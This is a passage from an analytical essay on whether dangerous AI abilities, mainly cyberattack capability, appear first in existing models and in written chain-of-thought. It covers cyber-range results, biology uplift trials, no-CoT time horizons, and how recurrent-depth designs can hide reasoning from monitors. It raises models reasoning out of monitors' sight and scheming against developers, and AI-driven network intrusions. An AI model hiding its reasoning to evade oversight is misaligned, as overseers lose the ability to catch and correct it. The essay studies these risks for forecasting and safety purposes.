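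These seven cases aren't a random sample, because people rarely publish expensive runs that fail. Anthropic gives an unusually full account of one attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. An employee asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt it, and the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens and produced a new lower bound, but not a proof. If the employee had given up after the first session, outsiders would probably never have heard about the 650 failures. Nobody can calculate a success rate from OpenAI's 372 results, either, without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

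A published score can be misleading if it leaves out unanswered questions. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the missing answers count as wrong, it scored about 30%, well below its result at the medium setting. ARC Prize disclosed the figures but kept them off its leaderboard.

The missing runs can bias the record either way. If ten groups spend heavily on an old model and only the one that succeeds publishes, scaffolds will look more reliable than they are. But once a new model has solved a problem, few people will pay to find out whether the old one could have solved it, so older models will look weaker than they are. The ETH case would allow a fairly clean test, since OpenAI released Astra before either refutation existed. Someone could give Astra the problem without internet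 access, at several budgets up to many times 14 million tokens, and commit in advance to publishing the result.

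## Have dangerous capabilities appeared first this way?

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence on dangerous capabilities because evaluators can build a mock company network, record how far a model gets in attacking it, and repeat the attack with other models and larger budgets. A given model can do much more with a larger budget, but new models were still the first to take over whole networks.

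### Ten times the budget or a newer model?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many such steps.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives time horizons for the capture-the-flag tasks at two budgets. The model has to succeed 80% of the time, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

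| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Frontier (trend line through the best models) | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The recent model did better with the large budget than the frontier did with the small one. Increasing the budget twentyfold multiplied its time horizon by six or seven, while moving to the frontier at the same budget multiplied it by three or three and a half. If the gain is steady across that range, ten times the budget multiplies the horizon by a little over four. AISI had estimated that time horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, so a tenfold increase in budget would raise the horizon about as much as nine or ten months of new models.

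The larger budget improves the recent model's result by 2.6 doublings, and moving to the frontier then adds another 1.8, so E/(E + D) is 59% if people started with 2.5 million tokens per task and moved to 50 million only later. That would be strong support for the existing-model claim, but if someone had used 50 million on release day, E would have been zero. They could easily have afforded it, since AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with that limit at around $10 and the maximum below $60.

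The newer model mattered more on longer attacks. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens and never finished in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 might still be able to finish, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

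The large budget was also necessary, since no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The first complete takeover therefore came from a new model that had a large budget from the start. Anthropic later gave AISI a version of Mythos Preview saved at a later stage of its development. It finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also finished a second range, based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never finished the second range, although with so few attempts some of the improvement could be luck.

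Older models also get less out of a large budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, measured how fast each model was still improving when it reached the token limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

This is g from the earlier formula, the gain from a tenfold budget, measured at the top of the tested range. A model counted as having levelled off if g was below 1 percentage point. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score.

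McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, giving them the same scaffold and budgets. Newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They didn't consistently need fewer tokens. Splitting a budget into ten separate attempts generally helped older models more than newer ones, so someone using an old model may do better with many fresh attempts than with one very long run.

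None of this tests the reasoning-first claim directly. McFadyen and colleagues ran all six models at high reasoning effort, so their results don't show how the models would have done without CoT. Comparing performance with and without CoT on a range would also be hard to define, as with long proofs, because even without CoT the model can read its earlier commands and the replies. The first successful attacks of this length were therefore almost certain to involve a lot of text, but that text need not explain what the model intended.

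### A network with no planted weakness

AISI built a weak path into its earlier ranges for the model to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted path. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

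| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The counts, times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

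The result doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards on all three models, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so safeguards cannot explain why Sol failed.

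Sol's failure counts against the existing-model claim. A better scaffold might have helped it, as one did on ARC-AGI-3, but going from no successes to success in every run is a much larger change than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This is the large step between models raised as a concern in the argument about E and D. OpenAI's ratings also separated the two models: it rated Sol's cyber capability as High and later rated Astra's as Critical. The NCSC titled its 2026 piece on the development *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

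One of the two successful models, GPT-6 Astra, was already an existing model when AISI published its results in December, having been on sale since September. Its success still doesn't support the claim, because OpenAI had recognized the danger before releasing Astra. The range results added detail about an ability the model had at release.

Independent tests earlier in the year had given little reason to expect such consistent success. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported that leading systems could exploit real flaws and make progress through simulated company networks, but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in. The ranges differ, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, someone relying on the June results would have badly underestimated what attackers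 could do in December.

### Was Mythos Preview a real jump?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations so they could secure their software first. It described the model as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each ability separately.

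Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws than any earlier model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equally good often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests that both models had nearly mastered.

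The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 large organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

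Two pieces of evidence suggest that dangerous capabilities have appeared first this way. The security startup AISLE reported that some small, openly available models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But Anthropic had already identified those flaws, and recognizing a flaw in a piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. The better evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already been using several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, evidently because the earlier tools had caught most of what it could find.

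Recognizing flaws isn't enough if a model also raises many false alarms. In a program with 100,000 pieces of code, 20 of them with a serious flaw, a model that recognizes 80% of the flaws but wrongly flags 2% of the sound code would report 16 real flaws and about 2,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.02%, it would report the same 16 and about 20 false ones. The first list could take a team months to check, and the second perhaps a few days.

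Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Its skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit serves as a checker by proving that the flaw is real. The existing-model claim therefore fits finding flaws fairly well, at least where people can check the results, but it does not fit writing exploits.

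People who followed the field had some warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points to sophisticated cyber abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, also saw no break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger. But the warning came from a series of new models, each better than the last, rather than from someone getting much more out of an old one.

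### What attackers have done with existing models

Attackers usually have to work with models that are already available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a campaign, made public in November 2025, whose operators built a scaffold around a commercial coding agent and used it to break into networks. This is probably the clearest support from a real attack for the claim that new dangerous capabilities appear first in existing models, because the developer had sold the agent for ordinary programming and the operators built the rest of the system themselves.

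A year later this approach had become common. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were combining ready-made scaffolds, originally written to test defences, with cheap models that anyone can download or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already have obtained.

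Better scaffolds for existing models have so far mainly let more people carry out familiar attacks. This is a serious danger, but a forecaster who watches only for new abilities will miss it, because the damage can grow quickly while the best result on every benchmark stays the same.

### Biology

In biology, developers strengthened their safeguards before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it had never applied to a model before, including filters meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for requiring them, but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first system with High capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution.

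Both systems could reason at length, which fits the reasoning-first claim, but reasoning alone doesn't explain the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4, could also write a long chain of thought, yet Anthropic left it under the ordinary protections. The difference was that Opus 4 was more capable. ChatGPT agent combined a reasoning model with a web browser and a command line, so it could look up information and run programs. OpenAI had already warned in February, when it released an earlier research tool based on o3, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its customers therefore had a few months' notice, based on a weaker system that used both reasoning and tools.

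Neither case supports the claim about existing models, because the developers acted when they released new systems, not after users discovered dangerous capabilities in old ones. The cases also don't show how much CoT contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to repeat its biology tests on the same model with reasoning switched off, and again without tools.

Test scores in biology are also a poor guide to what people can do in practice. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who planned a biological threat on paper with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

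In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of one person. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but each difference was small enough to be chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction to more than twice the success rate.

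So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. But it shows that a large lead on written tests doesn't necessarily bring a similar advantage in the lab, where novices also need manual skill and have to notice when something has gone wrong. A model can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself, however, so the results on AISI's ranges are much closer to the actual danger.

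### Dangerous abilities that need little reasoning

A long attack gives a model many chances to use written reasoning. Other dangerous abilities consist of recalling a fact, recognizing a pattern or writing a convincing paragraph. For these, the ceilings n and c may be nearly the same, so perhaps no weaker model will show the ability with CoT before a stronger one has it without CoT.

Medical questions are a harmless example of a task where a larger token budget helped little. McFadyen and colleagues used HealthBench, which scores models' replies in health conversations against a checklist written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens improved scores by only 0.3 points on average, and all six models had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, a tenfold increase in the budget improved scores by 11.7 percentage points.

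Reasoning may still be useful in medicine. The models already reasoned before each reply, so the experiment shows only that a much larger reasoning budget added almost nothing. Letting them submit several replies and counting the best one raised the score by about 14 points, but someone using a model for advice would need to know which reply was best. The small gain from extra tokens might also be due to the automatic grader or the scaffold. Even so, it agrees with what Sprague and colleagues found for CoT on questions that depend on knowledge.

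The possible sources of warning differ among the three kinds of ability. If a danger depends on recall, evaluators would have to test each new model's knowledge before release. Recognition may appear early and in small models, as AISLE's results suggest for software flaws. A weaker model may then show the ability first, but only because the task is easy for it, and its reasoning may contain nothing useful to a monitor.

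Persuasion may depend less on a model's size than on how people train and instruct it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. Someone could therefore make an existing model much more persuasive without giving it a longer CoT. If this training counts as improving an existing model, the result supports the existing-model claim but not the reasoning-first claim.

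Few large disasters would depend on such an ability alone. A biological attack requires months of planning and physical work as well as knowledge. Manipulating an election involves choosing targets and reacting to events as well as writing messages. A model that helps with the longer parts of the work would have to plan in some form, so those parts may still give warning. The risk is greatest when people can already do everything else and lack only the fact or text the model supplies.

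### What small test budgets hide

Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability in an existing model if they stop each attempt too soon, which is called under-elicitation. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, about 8% of capture-the-flag tasks were solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. AISI gives the illustration of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A difference of that size could decide whether the model crosses a danger threshold.

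Small token budgets hide a model's ability on the longest tasks first. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly as the time a person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task typically takes a model millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a model has a fair chance on short tasks and almost none on the long ones that would worry evaluators most.

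The same limit makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra budget. Forecasters who rely on small, fixed budgets can therefore underestimate both what the newest model can do and how quickly models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that even at small budgets, the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

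Evaluators can't always make up for short attempts by running more of them. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, which is far better than 30%. But the 5% may be an average of tasks the model always solves and tasks too long to solve in 2 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a large budget into ten attempts added only 3 to 6 percentage points on the software and mathematics tasks, where a model has to build on its earlier work.

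Tests can leave out more than money. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and described their results as a lower bound. Most ranges also lack defenders, which affects results in the other direction, since a model that sets off alarms may get much less far against a real security team. In a RAND report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now probably need active defenders, even though defenders make tests harder and more expensive to run.

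How often new abilities seem to appear in existing models depends partly on how carefully developers test models before release. If Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones with a limit of 10 million tokens, it would have seen no complete takeover, and a customer who later used 100 million would have seemed to discover a new ability in an old model. AISI used the larger limit and saw the ability in the month Anthropic announced the model.

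## How long is the gap between doing a task with written reasoning and without it?

The cyber tests measure what models can do with written reasoning, but not how much later models can do the same without it. As with time horizons, "can do" here means succeeding half the time. Most measurements without written reasoning come from mathematics, where an answer can be a single number.

### A formula for lead time

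Let C be the length, in skilled-human time, of the longest task that any model can do today with CoT, and N the length of the longest that any model can do without it. Suppose C doubles every T(C) months and N doubles every T(N) months. Models with CoT will then reach a task of length h in T(C) × log₂(h/C) months from now, a negative number if they have already reached it. Models without CoT will reach it in T(N) × log₂(h/N) months. The lead time is the difference:

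L(h) = T(N) × log₂(h/N) − T(C) × log₂(h/C)

When h doubles, both logarithms rise by 1, so the lead time changes by T(N) − T(C). The lead time therefore grows with task length if no-CoT capability doubles more slowly than CoT capability, and shrinks if it doubles faster. If both double at the same rate T, the lead time is T × log₂(C/N) for tasks of every length. For the longest task that models can do with CoT today, h equals C, so the second term is zero and the lead time is T(N) × log₂(C/N).

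In the table, T(N) is 9 months and T(C) is 3.6 months, which match estimates discussed below. The starting values, 4 minutes for N and 256 minutes for C, are invented.

| Task length | First done with CoT | First done without CoT | Lead time | Lead time if N jumps to 32 minutes today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 14.4 months ago | in 18 months | 32.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 64 minutes | 7.2 months ago | in 36 months | 43.2 months | 16.2 months |
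| 256 minutes | today | in 54 months | 54 months | 27 months |

Each doubling of the task's length adds 5.4 months. The last column shows what happens if a new model suddenly multiplies N by eight. Eight is three doublings, so tasks that models still can't do without CoT become possible without it 3 × 9 = 27 months sooner. The 16-minute task becomes possible only 18 months sooner, because the new model can do it immediately. A jump in C, like the one reasoning models brought, lengthens the lead time for tasks that no model could do before.

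### Measurements in mathematics

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, wanted to know how much thinking a model can do where nobody can read it, since a model that thinks well in this way could more easily scheme against its developers. Greenblatt gave models a set of easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. Each problem had an estimated human time, and Greenblatt fitted a curve to the results by METR's method for time horizons. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.) The curve has the form

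p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^s)

where p is the chance of success on a problem of length h, s is how steeply that chance falls as problems get longer, and H is the horizon. When h equals H, p is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a no-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt got the human times by asking Opus 4.5, with reasoning, to estimate how long each problem would take the median entrant in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but would have preferred real timings. If the model overestimates all the times by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor but the doubling time is still right. If it overestimates the times for hard problems by a larger factor, progress also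 looks faster than it is.

Greenblatt had also found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improves answers given without written reasoning, so 3.5 minutes understates what Opus 4.5 can do in that condition. The figure is still a reasonable starting point for a trend. On that trend, the best model would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026.

Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had tested before could manage only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. The December 2026 report for AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),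 found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

AISI's first estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, based on a short period of testing around its release in September. AISI warned then that contamination might have inflated the estimate, since some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data. A model that remembers an answer doesn't have to work it out, so contamination raises no-CoT scores in particular. It could also have inflated the later figure.

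*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate attempt, which used 37 sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to crosswords. The researchers told Astra to make the answer the first token of its reply, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. But Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, so those sets had few of the failures needed to fit a curve. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, which the researchers didn't believe.

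The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the fitted horizon to about 19 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 minutes to an hour. One reader asked what justified the assumption, since it changed the result so much. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles. It solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar but involve arithmetic. Their best guess for the overall horizon was 15 to 40 minutes.

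They didn't need imaginary tasks to get their result for competition mathematics, because Astra got 77% of the problems right, which left enough failures to fit a curve. The table compares this result with AISI's estimates and with the 7 minutes that Greenblatt's trend predicted.

| Estimate for Astra in mathematics | No-CoT horizon | Ahead of the trend by |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, fitted curve | 15 minutes | 10 months |
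| Same data, median after resampling | 24 minutes | 16 months |
| AISI, September | 30 minutes | 19 months |
| AISI, December | 40 minutes | 23 months |

The comparison is rough because the problems and the methods of estimating human times differ. But even the lowest figure is more than twice the trend value.

A horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. The curve behind Astra's overall horizon of 19 minutes is shallow, with an s of about 0.55, so requiring Astra to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time cuts the horizon to about a minute and a half. A model that has to make a reliable plan in a single pass may therefore be much more limited than its 50% horizon suggests.

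### A lead time of about two years

The AIME makes it possible to work out a lead time within mathematics alone. It has 15 problems and lasts three hours, which allows 12 minutes for each, and every answer is a whole number. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that o1 had solved 74% of that year's problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. That is the date with CoT. Without CoT, the best models before Astra had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so a 12-minute problem was probably still too hard for them. Astra reached it in September 2026 on every estimate in the table, which gives

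L(12 minutes) = September 2026 − September 2024 = 24 months

On Greenblatt's trend, going from 3.5 to 12 minutes would have taken 1.8 doublings, or 16 months from the release of Opus 4.5. Models would then have reached 12 minutes without CoT in March 2027, about 30 months after they did with it. Astra's jump shortened that lead time by about half a year.

Many entrants run out of time or can't solve the harder AIME problems at all, so a typical problem may take longer than the 12 minutes allowed. If it really takes 30 minutes, the lead time would be longer than two years and might not have ended yet. AISI's estimates still put Astra at or above 30 minutes, but the estimates of 15 and 24 minutes don't.

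The coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 give a similar result, and they don't require human completion times because models have been tested on the same kind of task with and without a CoT. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 76% with a long CoT in December 2024. In September 2026, Astra solved 92% of a set of 413 puzzles with no CoT, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The lead time was therefore at most 21 months, unless Astra remembered some of the puzzles, many of which had been public for years.

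For harder mathematics, the formula gives a much longer lead time. OpenAI reported that Astra, with reasoning, solves nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Suppose such a problem would take an expert 40 hours. Starting from AISI's 40 minutes, no-CoT capability would need to grow sixtyfold, which is 5.9 doublings, or 53 months at nine months per doubling. Starting from the 6 minutes of earlier models, it would have needed 78 months. Astra's jump would therefore have shortened the lead time by about two years, leaving more than four years. These figures are very uncertain because they extend a trend by about six doublings, and a problem of that length may contain more sequential steps than any single pass allows.

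### Why the software horizons don't give the answer

Most measurements of what models can do with written reasoning come from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks and how long they take human experts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

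Comparing these figures with the ones for mathematics gives a rough lead time, though the comparison may be misleading. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours with CoT and 3.5 minutes without, a ratio of 86, or 6.4 doublings. At nine months per doubling, the lead time for a five-hour task would be 58 months. The same calculation with Astra's 40 minutes and the 27-hour horizon gives 48 months.

Neither result means much, because the five hours is how long professionals take on programming tasks, while the 3.5 minutes is how long teenagers take on contest mathematics problems. A model on METR's tasks can also run its code, read the error messages and try again, whereas a model in Greenblatt's test gets one chance to produce a number, so some of the difference between five hours and 3.5 minutes comes from the scaffold rather than CoT. To find the lead time in software, METR would have to give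 the same tasks and tools to a model that acts without writing out its reasoning. That model could still read back its earlier commands, as on a cyber range, so its horizon would probably be much longer than 3.5 minutes.

The software horizons themselves are also uncertain. Cotra notes that the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would take to do them. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR found that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

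In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. An error of that size in C but not in N would change the lead time by almost 11 months. If C and N came from the same tasks, the error would cancel out in C/N.

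The doubling times are therefore more useful than the horizons. Horizons double every nine months without CoT and every 3.6 months with it, which suggests that longer tasks have longer lead times. This comparison still mixes mathematics with software, but models with CoT have gone from school contests to research problems in two years, so their horizon in mathematics can hardly have doubled more slowly than every nine months.

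For some tasks the lead time has not started, because no model can do them yet with or without CoT. METR's update also included work that depends on judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour horizon doesn't apply to this kind of work.

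### Better prediction means less need to write

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and later train it to hold conversations or reason at length. Perplexity measures how badly the base model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and the correct one after that 1/8, its perplexity on the two is √(2 × 8) = 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

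Getting better at predicting text should make a model better at working without CoT, because people often write down a result without the steps that led to it. A base model has to do the multiplication in a single pass to predict the number that follows "47 × 86 =". It also has a single pass to work out the last line of a short proof or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. Training on such text rewards the ability that a no-CoT test measures.

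In OpenAI's study of its own models, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues found that no-CoT reasoning improved as base models reached lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning mattered more for a model's ability to control what appears in its CoT. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect signs of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through CoT to get harder as models become more intelligent.

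Lead times can lengthen or shorten depending on how developers improve their models. Better pretraining improves performance both with and without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on long problems mainly improves performance with written reasoning, so it lengthens the lead time. If developers get most of their progress from pretraining for a while, performance without written reasoning can catch up.

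In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates the balance between the two. He measured how fast the scores of open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index rise at fixed perplexity. They rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the recent progress with reasoning did not depend on better prediction. If no-CoT capability followed perplexity alone, that half would have raised C and left N unchanged. Ivanov doesn't know whether the leading commercial models behave the same way.

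Outsiders can now check some of this, because OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Despite this, Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure of how advanced their models are, and some people would go further and limit it.

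### Recurrent depth

Developers can also give a model more steps before each token by running some of its layers more than once, a design called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. The model sends its internal numbers back to an earlier layer and through the same layers again, one or more times, before it produces the token. For example, a 60-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers three times applies 100 layers of computation to each token without any added parameters.

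The Chinese technology site 新智元 explains the design in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) and describes two earlier results. In a 2025 Google paper, k layers repeated L times came close to the performance of an ordinary network with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. In another study, a model with 3.5 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 50 billion after enough passes through its loop.

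The extra steps happen before the model writes anything, so nobody can read them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring how much unreadable computation an architecture allows. The measure is the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly the number of layers, because each new token restarts the count. For a looped transformer, it is the number of layers multiplied by the number of times the model runs each one.

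Latent reasoning would increase a model's depth far more, because the model would pass numbers from one step to the next instead of written text. A model with 100 layers that runs them all twice has a depth of about 200. If the same model used latent reasoning over 10,000 tokens, the count would not restart at each token, and the depth would be about two million. Recurrent depth adds much less unless the developer uses a very large number of loops.

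### Is Astra above the trend?

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth and that this could hide part of its reasoning. Greenblatt responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In a 2025 position paper, he and his co-authors had asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

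OpenAI attributes most of the loss of monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence, not to its architecture or to any training that punished the model for what it wrote. Pachocki also said that the depth of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was still at most twice that of GPT-4. If so, recurrent depth alone can hardly explain a rise from 6 minutes to 40, since at most twice as many steps would have to carry a model through problems almost seven times as long. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much depth OpenAI added between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

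The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause, in an article that the Chinese site 机器之心 translated as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He argues that Astra writes shorter CoTs because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to correct. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concludes that some of Sol's reasoning is hidden. This explains the shorter CoTs well, but it doesn't explain how Astra solves hard problems when it can't write out any reasoning.

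Astra's lead of 10 to 23 months over Greenblatt's trend is not necessarily evidence against OpenAI's explanation, because the trend only tracks capability by date. If Astra's base model was also much better than its predecessors, OpenAI's explanation predicts a jump in no-CoT capability. A fairer test would compare models by perplexity, to see whether Astra does better without CoT than expected for a model with its perplexity.

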